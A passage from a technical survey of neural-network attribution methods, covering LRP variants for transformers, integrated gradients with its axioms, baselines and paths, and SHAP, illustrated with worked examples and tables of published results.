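If the network computes (x1 × x2) × x3, the final multiplication gives 12 to x3 and 12 to the product x1 × x2. The product's share is then divided equally, so x1 and x2 receive 6 each. If it computes x1 × (x2 × x3) instead, x1 receives 12 and the other two receive 6 each.

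| | x1 = 2 | x2 = 3 | x3 = 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (x1 × x2) × x3 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| x1 × (x2 × x3) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Leave-one-out, either way | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |

The brackets don't change the function, so AttnLRP's rule is not implementation invariant. The alpha-beta rule fails in the same way on networks A and B, but here no contribution has been dropped. Instead, the input that enters last gets a double share. Achtibat and colleagues' rule for a product of N factors gives each one 1/N, which would be 8 for each input here. The discrepancy arises because networks multiply two factors at a time.

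Attention also involves three factors, since it multiplies queries by keys and the result by values. In a standard transformer, the softmax between the two multiplications fixes their order. Linear attention leaves out the softmax, so either multiplication can come first without changing the output. You et al. built two small linear-attention networks with the same weights but different multiplication orders, and both classified handwritten digits with 85% accuracy. AttnLRP's attributions for the two networks had a correlation of 0.79, while integrated gradients and leave-one-out each gave identical attributions for both.

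However, invariance did not lead to agreement with leave-one-out. Integrated gradients had a correlation of −0.37 with it, and AttnLRP had correlations of 0.07 and −0.07 for the two networks. You and colleagues suggest only that a similar violation may exist for standard attention.

### Does the softmax rule help?

You and colleagues then tested CP-LRP and AttnLRP on BERT, a 12-layer language model, after training it on film reviews from SST and IMDB. They masked one token at a time, recorded the change in the predicted class's logit, and correlated these leave-one-out scores with each method's attributions. They also ran insertion and deletion tests, which remove tokens in order of relevance and track the output. The last column shows the gap in output between removing the least relevant tokens first and removing the most relevant first, so a larger number is better.

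| Dataset | Method | Correlation with leave-one-out | Insertion and deletion gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 |
| SST | CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| SST | Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| IMDB | AttnLRP | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| IMDB | CP-LRP | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| IMDB | Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 3.14 |

On SST, CP-LRP agrees much better with leave-one-out than AttnLRP does, although AttnLRP is slightly ahead on insertion and deletion. On IMDB, the two methods agree with leave-one-out about equally well, and CP-LRP is ahead on insertion and deletion. You et al. describe the SST pattern as general, but the IMDB results don't fit it. Integrated gradients had a correlation of about zero with leave-one-out on both datasets.

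To find out in which layers the softmax rule worked badly, they switched only some layers from AttnLRP to CP-LRP. On SST, switching the last six layers raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.55, slightly better than switching all twelve. Switching the first six raised it only to 0.29. The results on IMDB were again different. Switching the first seven layers raised the correlation slightly, to 0.30, while switching only the last two reduced it to 0.20. The conclusion that the rule fails most in middle and late layers therefore rests mainly on the SST results.

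You and colleagues offer two explanations for the errors. When all the scores are equal, the softmax still spreads attention evenly, and AttnLRP can credit inputs for this default. The rule also depends on slopes at the current scores, which may be a poor guide to what happens when a token is removed. This second problem resembles the saturation that affects gradients. In the earlier example, raising the first score from 1.1 to 10 would bring its attention weight very close to 1. The softmax would then be almost flat, and the scores would receive only about 0.002 of the 2 units of relevance that reach the weights, even though removing the high score would shift the layer's attention elsewhere.

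These results do not settle which method is more faithful, because the two measures conflict. Leave-one-out does worse than both LRP methods on the insertion and deletion test for IMDB, with a gap of 3.14. It undervalues redundant inputs, and long reviews often repeat the same opinion. Agreement with leave-one-out is desirable for predicting the effect of deleting a single word, but it is a poor target for dividing credit among words that repeat or depend on each other.

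### Relevance for positions

Attention by itself ignores word order, so transformers add a positional encoding. Older models start by adding a position vector to each token's vector. Many newer ones use rotary encoding, which rotates the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues noticed in *Revisiting LRP* (2025) that earlier LRP methods for transformers assigned no relevance to either kind of encoding.

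PA-LRP treats each input as a token together with its position. When the position is encoded as an added vector, the method uses the epsilon rule to divide relevance between the token and the position. For rotary encoding, it treats the rotation in each layer as another factor in a product and gives it half of the relevance of the rotated queries and keys. A token's final score is the sum of the positive relevance of its content and of its position in every layer. Because this sum leaves out negative relevance, the final scores may not add up to the output, even though the propagation rules conserve relevance.

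Bakish and colleagues used a version of the test that adds tokens back to a blank text in order of relevance, and measured how far the model's output remained from the original. For LLaMA 2-7B on IMDB reviews, the error fell from 7.63 with AttnLRP to 6.52 with their method. For LLaMA 3-8B, it fell from 66.4 to 61.3 on multiple-choice questions, but only from 41.7 to 40.5 when predicting the next word of Wikipedia articles.

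Using the relevance of positions alone gave the most surprising results. On the smaller Tiny-LLaMA, it reduced the error from 8.07 to 3.92, a fall of 51%. Bakish and colleagues quote that percentage for their full method, which reduced the error to 4.92, a fall of 39%. When they instead removed the least relevant tokens from a complete text, the full method did slightly worse than AttnLRP on this model (4.08 against 4.03). Results for image transformers were also mixed. The output held up better than with AttnLRP when they removed the least relevant patches first, but in half of the comparisons it fell more slowly than with AttnLRP when they removed the most relevant ones first. Positional relevance carries information that AttnLRP leaves out, but adding it does not improve every measure.

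### DynamicLRP: rules for operations

Most LRP software attaches a rule to each type of layer, so every new architecture requires new code. Lee and Millan Arias (2025) avoid this in *Always Keep Your Promises* with DynamicLRP, which works on the computation graph. This graph records the elementary operations, such as additions and matrix multiplications, that a framework like PyTorch tracks to compute gradients. DynamicLRP has rules for 47 operations and follows the graph backward from the output.

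PyTorch's computation graph stores only the values needed to compute gradients. The gradient of a + b is 1 for both terms, so PyTorch does not keep a and b, but LRP uses them to divide the relevance. When a value is missing, DynamicLRP postpones the step, creates a placeholder called a promise, and continues down the graph until it finds a stored value. It recomputes the missing value from the stored one and then completes the step.

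DynamicLRP's rules covered 31,440 of 31,465 operations (99.92%) across 15 models for text, images and audio. One of the models was Mamba, a language model that doesn't use attention. Covering a model's operations lets the software produce an attribution but doesn't guarantee that the attribution is faithful. Lee and Millan Arias tested faithfulness on four models. On an image transformer, DynamicLRP matched AttnLRP's score of 1.46 and ran faster (9.7 steps per second against 6.0), but used more memory (1.6 GB against 0.96 GB). On VGG16, an older image network, it scored 1.77 against 1.69 for Zennit, a standard LRP library, but ran slower. On two question-answering models, the most relevant token fell inside the model's own answer 97% and 99% of the time.

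The tie with AttnLRP doesn't support AttnLRP's softmax rule, because DynamicLRP skipped the softmax in that test, as CP-LRP does. Rules for operations also don't settle the older choices about how to divide relevance. For additions, Lee and Millan Arias suggest dividing relevance between the two terms in proportion to their absolute values, much like the split that Bach and colleagues rejected for linear classifiers. Because the attributions follow the computation graph, splitting relevance equally between the two factors of each product would still give results that depend on where the brackets are.

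### Explaining a language model's mistakes

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, applied AttnLRP to errors that language models make on standard benchmarks. They explained the difference between the logits of the wrong token and a better alternative, rather than the wrong token's logit alone. Taking the difference cancels the evidence that supports both tokens equally. If a model writes "7" where "9" would have been right, a positive attribution marks a word that raised the logit of "7" relative to that of "9". They also traced relevance between layers to build a graph of the model's internal steps, an approach related to circuit discovery.

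Finding a suitable pair of tokens was difficult. Four language models proposed the first token at which the answer went wrong, and human annotators checked the cases where at least two models agreed. Replacing the wrong token with the alternative had to correct the answer. The wrong token's logit also had to exceed the alternative's by more than 1, meaning the model preferred the wrong token by odds of at least 2.7 to 1.

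| Benchmark | Task | Failures collected | Share with a clean pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 265 | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 | Long tasks for agents | 300 | 17.0% |
| MATH | Mathematics | 91 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | Writing code | 270 | 19.6% |

Together, these cases make up about 196 of 926 failures, roughly one in five. The percentages measure how often Tan and colleagues could pose a clear attribution question, not how often the attribution explained the error. They assessed usefulness qualitatively, finding that the method gave informative signals in some cases but was "not universally applicable". Their models were small, with fewer than 8 billion parameters. Many failures may have no single decisive token, for example when a model adopts a bad plan early and every later step follows from it.

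Allouche and Keshet (2026), in *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, used AttnLRP to change a model's answers about images as well as to explain them. They found that the image often had less relevance when the model described an object that wasn't there. Before the model produces each token, their method slightly adjusts the keys and values to increase the image's relevance, while keeping the predictions close to the original ones. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, average accuracy on yes-or-no questions about whether an object was present rose from 79.8% to 87.9%. In a captioning test, the share of sentences that mentioned a nonexistent object fell from 52% to 42.7%, but the share of real objects that the captions included also fell, from 75.2% to 72%. The experiment supports using an image's total relevance as a signal for steering the model. It is less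 direct evidence about the relevance of individual tokens, because the method raises the relevance of the whole image without identifying which parts matter.

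## How integrated gradients sums gradients along a path from a baseline

LRP works from the activations at the input, and any baseline is implicit in its propagation rules. Integrated gradients uses an explicit baseline and sums gradients along a path from it to the input, so it includes changes in the output that the gradient at the input alone would miss.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a baseline x′.
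2. Take m evenly spaced points on the straight line from x′ to the input x.
3. Compute the gradients of the output at each point, and average them for each input.
4. Multiply each input's average gradient by the change in that input, xᵢ − x′ᵢ.

As m grows, the average approaches an integral, which gives the exact definition:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F/∂xᵢ at the point x′ + α(x − x′)] dα

Here α is the fraction of the line covered so far, and ∂F/∂xᵢ is the gradient of the output with respect to input i.

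Integrated gradients averages gradients along the path, so it captures an input's effect even when the function has saturated and the gradient at the input is 0. For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average gradient is ½ and x changes by 2, so x receives an attribution of 1, equal to the whole increase in the output.

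### Why the attributions add up

When the inputs move a short distance along the line, the output changes by roughly the sum of each input's gradient times its movement. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, adding up these changes over the whole line gives F(x) − F(x′). Integrated gradients adds up the same terms but keeps a separate total for each input, so the totals sum to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

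With a finite number of points the sum is only approximate, and the error shows whether there are enough of them. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the sum within 5% of the correct total, and they advise adding points if it is further off. A translation network needed 100 to 1,000 because it was highly nonlinear. The earlier example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), between 0 and 1, shows how the error shrinks:

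| Points | Attribution of x | Share of the increase missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.034 | 97% |
| 10 | 0.766 | 23% |
| 50 | 0.944 | 5% |
| 300 | 0.985 | 1% |
| Exact integral | 0.993 | 0% |

With a single point, the only gradient is the one at the input, so integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline reduces to gradient times input, as Cui and Fan (2026) note in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*. Accurate attributions must have the correct sum, but a correct sum doesn't prove that each attribution is accurate, since errors for different inputs can cancel.

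Completeness also lets users add up the attributions of a group of inputs. In a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target, Sundararajan and colleagues found that pairs of bonded atoms accounted for 46% of one molecule's score, and all other pairs for −3%. They also used individual attributions to find faults. In a related network, several atoms in the same molecule had identical attributions despite having different neighbors, which led to the discovery of a flaw in the architecture. Another network, which sorted questions by type, had learned to treat the name "Charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question.

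### The min function from different baselines

For min(x1, x2) at (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0), x1 is smaller than x2 at every point on the path after the start, so the gradient is 1 for x1 and 0 for x2. The attributions are 1 × 1 = 1 for x1 and 3 × 0 = 0 for x2, and they are the same for networks A and B.

The result matches gradient times input and has the same weakness. It gives x2 no credit, because the line never passes through a region where x2 limits the output. Sundararajan and colleagues call x1 the critical variable, but they concede that preferring this attribution to SHAP's equal split is "somewhat subjective".

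A baseline of (4, 1) changes the picture. On the way to (1, 3), x1 falls by 3 and x2 rises by 2. The two are equal at 60% of the line's length, at the point (2.2, 2.2). Before that point x2 is smaller and has a gradient of 1, and after it x1 is smaller and has a gradient of 1. The attributions are:

- x1: −3 × 0.4 = −1.2
- x2: 2 × 0.6 = +1.2

The attributions add up to 0, which is correct because the output is 1 at both ends of the path. In between, the increase in x2 raised the output to 2.2 and the decrease in x1 brought it back to 1.

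| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Share of the line where x2 is smaller | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 33% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (4, 1) | 1 | 60% | −1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |

All three rows explain the same output of the same function. Each is correct for its own baseline.

The method fails at the input (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), because the line between them runs along x1 = x2, where the function has a kink and the gradients don't exist. Lerma and Lucas (2021) point out in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* that the original proof of completeness overlooked such cases, and they prove a version that holds for common networks as long as the gradients exist almost everywhere on the line. Software still returns an answer when the gradients don't exist, because it usually gives a ReLU a slope of 0 when its weighted sum is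 exactly 0. The attributions are then (1, 0) for network A and (0, 1) for network B, so in this case even integrated gradients depends on the implementation.

An input rarely lands exactly on a kink, but being close to one is enough to make its attributions unstable. With a baseline of (0, 0), the input (1, 1.01) gives (1, 0), while (1, 0.99) gives (0, 0.99). The output falls by only 0.01, but all the credit moves from the first feature to the second. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions*, warn that integrated gradients can be hypersensitive to the input for a common class of functions.

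### The axioms and the 2017 claim

Sundararajan and colleagues didn't justify their method mainly by experiment. They had found that tests could not separate the faults of an attribution method from those of the network, or from the effects of feeding it unnatural images. They argued instead from axioms, properties that any good method should have. Two of them are completeness and implementation invariance, and the other four are:

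- **Sensitivity:** if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and the outputs differ, that feature has a nonzero attribution.
- **Linearity:** if a network's output is a weighted sum of two other networks' outputs, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- **Dummy:** a feature that never affects the output has an attribution of zero.
- **Symmetry:** if swapping two features never changes the output, and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, their attributions are equal.

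Integrated gradients satisfies all six wherever the integral exists. Other methods might too, because a straight line is only one path from the baseline to the input. Summing gradients along any other path also gives a complete attribution, and Sundararajan and colleagues call all such procedures path methods.

Lerma and Lucas use the function x1 × x2 to show how the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) affects the attributions. On a graph of the path, the attribution of x1 is the area below the curve and that of x2 is the area above it. The straight line gives ½ to each. The curve x2 = x1² gives ⅓ to x1 and ⅔ to x2, although the two inputs play identical roles in the function.

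The 2017 paper claimed that integrated gradients is unique. It stated that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness, and that integrated gradients, which follows a straight line, is the only path method that preserves symmetry.

Support for the claim about path methods came from the economics of cost sharing, where a function gives the total cost of meeting every participant's demand. The Aumann-Shapley method raises all demands from zero in fixed proportions and charges each participant the marginal cost of each unit added to its demand. Suppose two towns demand 1 and 3 units of water, and the cost is the square of total demand, or 16. The marginal cost rises from 0 to 8 per unit as demand grows, averaging 4, so the towns pay 4 and 12. Replacing demands with inputs and cost with the network's output gives integrated gradients with a baseline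 of zero. Eric Friedman proved a theorem about path methods for cost sharing in 2004, and Sundararajan and colleagues later applied it to networks.

### Counterexamples and repairs

Lundstrom and colleagues showed that Friedman's theorem does not carry over to neural networks. Its proof relies on costs never falling when demand rises and on nobody paying a negative share, but a network's output can fall as an input rises. Without these restrictions, the four axioms also allow paths that overshoot and turn back.

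For example, a path for x1 × x2 from a baseline of (0, 0) to an input of (1, 1) could run (0, 0) → (2, 0) → (2, 1) → (1, 1). The attribution of x2 is then 2, and the attribution of x1 is −1, because x1 falls from 2 to 1 on the last stretch. The attributions sum to 1, which matches the change in output, and the method satisfies all four axioms. But a negative attribution for x1 makes little sense, because raising x1 never lowers the output in this region.

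Lundstrom and colleagues exclude such routes with another axiom, non-decreasing positivity. Under this axiom, no attribution may be negative if moving any input toward its actual value never lowers the output. They prove that the methods satisfying this axiom, completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly the averages over monotone routes, where every input moves only toward its actual value. The proof covers smooth functions and, with some conditions, ReLU networks. SHAP with a single baseline is one of these averages.

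The claim about symmetry fails too. Lerma and Lucas noticed that the symmetry axiom applies only when two features have equal values in both the input and the baseline. In all other cases, the path need not be straight. For the input (1, 3), a method could follow (0, 0) → (1, 0) → (1, 3) and give x2 all the credit for min(x1, x2). If the same method used a straight line whenever the axiom applied, it would satisfy every axiom on the 2017 list. Lerma and Lucas consider this counterexample artificial and see no reason to abandon straight lines without a justification, but it invalidates the proof of uniqueness.

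Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, replaced it with four sets of axioms that single out integrated gradients:

| Distinctive requirement | What it means | Other axioms |
|---|---|---|
| One monotone route, symmetry and scale invariance | Changing an input's units, such as Fahrenheit to Celsius, leaves the attributions unchanged | Linearity, dummy, completeness, non-decreasing positivity |
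| Proportionality | If the output depends only on the sum of the inputs, attributions from a zero baseline are proportional to the inputs' values | Linearity, completeness, scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity |
| Symmetric monotonicity | If one input's gradient is everywhere at least as large as another's, so is its attribution per unit of change, even across two different functions | Linearity, dummy, completeness, and either non-decreasing positivity or a version of the requirement for functions with kinks |
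| Division of products by exponent | In a product of powers, each input's share is proportional to its exponent | Attributions for polynomial approximations approach those for the function itself |

Scale invariance fixes the gap in the symmetry argument by requiring the path to have the same shape for every input and baseline. Symmetry makes the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) straight, so all the others must be straight too.

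The requirement about products shows most clearly how integrated gradients differs from SHAP. For x1¹⁰⁰ × x2, with both inputs equal to 2 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients attributes 100/101 of the output to x1, since x1 is 100 of the 101 factors, while SHAP attributes half to each input. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find the unequal division fairer. But the output is zero if either input is zero, so an equal split is also easy to defend.

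These theorems show that anyone who accepts one of the four lists and has chosen a baseline must use integrated gradients, but the lists themselves need a separate defense. Proportionality is natural when investors share a return on pooled money, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that it is less natural when the inputs are an age and a blood pressure. They think a single best method is unlikely to exist, and point out that no cost-sharing method has all the desirable properties. The theorems also don't determine which baseline to use, and in the min example changing the baseline moved all the credit from x1 to x2.

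### Choosing a baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero, so that the attributions explain the output itself and not only its difference from the baseline's score. They add that the baseline should also contain no signal, like a black image. A photograph of a microscope with tiny, carefully designed changes might score zero for "elephant", but the attributions would then partly reflect the microscope. For text, they replace each word's vector with zeros. No real word has this vector, but training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so zero is a reasonable stand-in for one.

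Cui and Fan reject the advice about scores. They studied DETR, which finds objects in photographs and outputs the coordinates of a box around each one. It outputs boxes even for a black image, and it is nearly impossible to find an image for which every coordinate is zero. They conclude that users should choose the baseline by looking only at the input, and should always read the attributions as explaining the difference between two outputs. This is sound advice for any network. Their proposal to judge explanations by how closely the attributions add up to that difference is less convincing, because a correct total doesn't show that the credit is divided well.

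A black baseline also gives every black pixel an attribution of zero, even if the network recognized a blackbird by its black feathers. The formula multiplies each average gradient by the difference between the input and the baseline, which is zero for a black pixel. One remedy, from a TensorFlow tutorial that Lundstrom and colleagues cite, is to average the attributions from a black and a white baseline.

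Expected gradients, which Gabriel Erion and colleagues introduced in 2021, extends this averaging to many baselines drawn from the training data:

EGᵢ = average over baselines x′ and fractions α of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × [∂F/∂xᵢ at the point x′ + α(x − x′)]

When integrated gradients is averaged over many baselines, it is enough in practice to compute the gradient at one random point on the line from each baseline to the input. The attributions add up to the output minus the average output over the baselines. Real examples are more natural baselines than a black image, and the result doesn't depend on a single baseline, but the average can hide differences between the comparisons. For the min function at the input (1, 3), the baselines (0, 0) and (4, 1) give attributions of (1, 0) and (−1.2, 1.2). The average is (−0.1, 0.6), so x1 gets a slightly negative attribution even though it equals the output.

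The average of the data is another common baseline, but it might describe a state that never occurs. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) raises this concern for models of physical systems such as the climate. An explicit baseline makes clear what the input is being compared with, but a network trained on realistic states may behave unpredictably at an impossible one. Even a straight line between two realistic states can pass through unphysical ones. Sarpong and Commey recommend that studies report both the baseline and the path.

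### Changing the path

Straight lines between images pass through faded or superimposed pictures, where gradients can fluctuate sharply. Several methods keep the baseline but take a different path. Guided integrated gradients, from Andrei Kapishnikov and colleagues, changes the pixels with the smallest gradients first, to avoid regions that add noise. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) proves that this preserves symmetry, because interchangeable pixels with equal values have equal gradients and so change together. The method loses linearity, however, because the path depends on the network, so the sum of two networks may follow a different path from either of them.

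*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reviews other paths. Blur integrated gradients starts from a blurred copy of the image and gradually sharpens it. IG² follows steep gradients to avoid flat regions. Manifold methods keep every point on the path plausible by using a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic images.

*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (November 2026) proposes changing how the method divides credit at each step. It starts from a general formula that divides the change in output between neighboring points among the inputs, using weights that add up to 1. Ordinary integrated gradients roughly corresponds to weights proportional to the gradients, and a method called IDGI corresponds to weights proportional to their squares. If two inputs move equally and have gradients of 3 and 1,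 the first receives 75% of the change under integrated gradients and 90% under IDGI. The attributions are complete in both cases.

Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026) also changed the weights in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, published in April. They average the attributions from many baselines spread along the straight line between the original baseline and the input. The gradient at a point contributes only to the attributions from baselines that lie before that point. With evenly spread baselines, this is the same as multiplying the gradient at each point by α, so gradients near the original baseline count for little. The attributions add up to F(x) minus the average output along the line, instead of F(x) − F(x′).

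Kamalov and colleagues prove that if the gradients contain random noise, this weighting cuts the variance of the attributions to a third. They ran 1,000 simulations for each of three simple functions, adding artificial noise to the gradients, and the variance with the weighting was 0.33 to 0.34 times the variance without it. They conclude that the method is more stable and needs no extra computation.

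The comparison is misleading because the attributions shrink too. The weights average ½, so the attributions for a linear function are half their usual size. Dividing ordinary integrated gradients by 2 would reduce the variance more, to a quarter. Relative to the size of the attributions, the noise in path-sampled integrated gradients is about 15% higher than in ordinary integrated gradients. The weighting also brings back part of the saturation problem. For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the method attributes only 0.25 of the function's increase of 1 to x, because the gradients are nonzero only in the half of the line where the weights are lowest. Kamalov and colleagues did not test the method on a trained network.

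### Counterfactual baselines in medicine

Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods in medical settings* that black images can be the wrong baseline for medical scans. Their clearest example is manometry, which records pressure in the esophagus. Some disorders appear as an absence of normal pressure, so the diseased part of the recording has values near zero. A baseline of zeros matches those values, so the attributions vanish where the disease is.

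They propose that a baseline should meet three conditions. The network should detect no evidence of disease in it, it should look like a real scan, and it should be close to the patient's own scan. A counterfactual, which shows the same scan as it might look if the patient were healthy, meets all three. They generated counterfactuals with two kinds of model. The first, a variational autoencoder (VAE), compresses a scan into a short code and reconstructs the scan from it. They adjusted this code until the classifier classified the scan as healthy. The second, a diffusion model, added noise to the scan and then removed it while steering toward a healthy result.

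A perfect counterfactual baseline would differ from the scan only where the disease is, so all attributions elsewhere would be zero. Geiger and colleagues prove that the largest possible error shrinks as the baseline gets closer to this perfect counterfactual.

The tests of the baselines used three collections of scans with the diseased regions annotated. The table gives the share of total attribution that fell outside those regions, so lower is better. Expected gradients used 50 baselines per scan.

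| Method or baseline | Manometry | Chest X-rays | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros (black) | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| All ones (white) | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Blurred scan | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Random noise | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Expected gradients, training scans | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Expected gradients, healthy training scans | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
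| IG² | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Counterfactual, VAE | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Counterfactual, diffusion | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

The counterfactual baselines did best overall, though a blurred scan did about as well for chest X-rays. Scans from other healthy people helped much less, which suggests that the baseline needs to resemble the particular patient. Subtracting the counterfactual from the scan, without using gradients, left 87% to 97% of the difference outside the marked regions, so the network's gradients add useful information. Even the best result for each collection left between 60% and 85% of the attribution outside those regions.

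A faithful attribution can overlap poorly with a doctor's annotation, because the classifier might rely on something outside the marked region, such as a medical device. Counterfactual baselines also have a built-in advantage when scored by overlap, because parts of the scan that the generator leaves unchanged automatically receive zero attribution.

Geiger and colleagues ran tests that replaced pixels in order of attribution, but did not treat the results as evidence of faithfulness because the tests failed a check. For the check, they took the attributions from the zero baseline and deleted everything outside the marked regions. This map should have done well if the tests measured faithfulness, but it did not on any of the three collections. The researchers suggest that either the classifier uses information outside the regions or replacing pixels creates unnatural scans, and say their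 experiment can't distinguish the two. If the classifier does use such information, the overlap scores in the table are also a poor guide. The main practical drawback is the extra computation needed to generate the counterfactuals.

### Causal paths

A straight-line path changes each input independently, but in the world one input often causes another. A transcription factor gene, for example, can switch on other genes. If a network predicts a cell's state from the activity of those other genes, integrated gradients assigns attribution to them but not to the transcription factor that controls them. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) addresses this. The user supplies a graph of which inputs cause which, and a second model learns to predict each input from its causes. An input's attribution is the sum of its direct effect on the output and its indirect effect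 through the inputs it influences.

Suppose the network outputs x2, and in the world x2 equals 2 × x1 plus other influences. With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients gives (0, 3). The causal method gives (2, 1), because 2 of the 3 units of x2 come from x1. These attributions still sum to 3, so completeness holds. But the network never uses x1, and a nonzero attribution for an unused input violates the dummy axiom. Michiels and colleagues deliberately give up this axiom because it would rule out credit for indirect causes.

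They ran three tests:

- **Synthetic data with known causes.** They ranked the inputs by attribution and compared the ranking with the true causal effects. For inputs with no causes of their own, the correlation was nearly perfect. Causal Shapley values, a version of SHAP that also uses a causal graph, came close but took much longer to compute. Ordinary integrated gradients was fastest and did considerably worse.
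- **Simulated gene activity.** The method was the best at finding the transcription factors that drove the simulation.
- **Blood cells treated with interferon-β, an immune signal.** No exact causal graph exists for these cells, so Michiels and colleagues used an approximate one from a database. Their method ranked the transcription factors that respond to interferon higher than integrated gradients or DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP, did. The two older methods were better at ranking the genes whose activity had changed most.

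Removing or reversing arrows in the graph made the attributions worse, although adding false arrows did little harm. If an unmeasured factor influences several inputs, the method wrongly counts its influence as a direct effect of those inputs.

The tests also give the method credit for finding causes in the data, which ordinary integrated gradients does not try to do. Michiels and colleagues describe their method as "true to the data" and advise against using it to debug a model. In the example above, someone checking whether the network relies on x1 would see an attribution of 2 and conclude that it does, even though changing x1 alone would not change the output.

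## How SHAP averages a feature's effect over subsets of features

Integrated gradients moves all the inputs away from the baseline together. SHAP adds the inputs, or features, one at a time and averages each feature's effect on the output over all possible orders.

This average is the Shapley value from cooperative game theory. A cooperative game has n players and a function v that gives the earnings v(S) of every subset S of the players, called a coalition. Suppose a singer can earn 100 dollars alone, a pianist 200, and the two together 500. If the singer comes first, she adds 100 and the pianist adds 400. If the pianist comes first, he adds 200 and the singer adds 300. On average the singer adds 200 and the pianist 300, and these shares sum to the 500 they earn together.

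For any number of players, the share of player i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every coalition S that does not include i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The difference v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) is i's marginal contribution, the change in the coalition's earnings when i joins. The fraction in front of this difference is the share of all n! orderings of the players in which exactly the members of S come before i. With three players, the weights are 1/3 for joining nobody, 1/6 for joining each of the other two players alone, and 1/3 for joining both.

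### Three properties and a uniqueness theorem

Lundberg and Lee start from a broad class of explanations that consist of a constant plus one number for each feature that is present. LRP and DeepLIFT both fit this description. They then require three properties:

- **Local accuracy:** the constant and the attributions add up to the model's output. This is completeness, with the constant as the output when no features are present.
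- **Missingness:** a feature that is absent from the input has an attribution of zero.
- **Consistency:** if the model changes so that a feature's marginal contribution to every coalition rises or stays the same, the feature's attribution does not fall.

According to their theorem, only the Shapley value has all three properties, so any other method in the class must violate local accuracy or consistency.

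The proof has a gap because it leaves out symmetry, which requires equal shares for players who make the same marginal contribution to every coalition. The proof builds on a 1985 theorem by H. P. Young that included this requirement, but Lundberg and Lee thought they could drop it. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gave a counterexample using the function x1 × x2 × x3 at the input (1, 1, 1). Suppose a method starts from a baseline of zeros and always adds the features in the order x1, x2, x3. The output stays at 0 until x3 is added, so x3 gets all the credit. This method has all three properties, but the Shapley value would give each feature 1/3. The theorem holds once symmetry is added back to the list.

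A more important limit is that the theorem takes the value function v as given. A game specifies earnings for every coalition, but a network only has outputs for complete inputs, so the user has to choose a rule for the model's output when only some features are present. Different rules lead to different Shapley values. Sundararajan and Najmi argue that the uniqueness result is therefore meaningless as a reason for choosing one version of SHAP over another.

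### The min function and the contrast with integrated gradients

The simplest rule gives missing features their baseline values. For min(x1, x2) at (1, 3), with a baseline of (0, 0), the four coalitions have these values:

| Features present | Input to the network | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0 |
| x1 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| x2 | (0, 3) | 0 |
| x1 and x2 | (1, 3) | 1 |

The feature added second contributes 1, and the feature added first contributes 0. Each feature comes second in half of the orders, so its Shapley value is ½. With only two features, the Shapley value is the average of a feature's leave-one-out score (1 for both features here) and its score when added alone (0 for both).

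Networks A and B receive the same attributions, because the calculation uses only their outputs. Exact SHAP values are therefore implementation invariant. Approximations that work through a network layer by layer can lose this property. Sundararajan and Najmi show that one of them, Deep SHAP, divides the credit for x1 × x2 × x3 differently depending on whether the network computes (x1 × x2) × x3 or x1 × (x2 × x3).

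Integrated gradients gives (1, 0) for the same input and baseline because it measures which feature the output responds to as both features rise in fixed proportions, and that feature is always x1. SHAP instead measures how much the output changes on average when a feature jumps from its baseline value to its actual value, with a random selection of the other features already at their actual values.

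Sundararajan and Najmi connect the two methods by dividing each feature's change into equal steps and treating every step as a separate player. For the min function, one step per feature gives (½, ½), two steps give (⅔, ⅓), and three give (¾, ¼). As the steps get smaller, the random routes get closer to the straight line that integrated gradients uses, and the attributions approach (1, 0).

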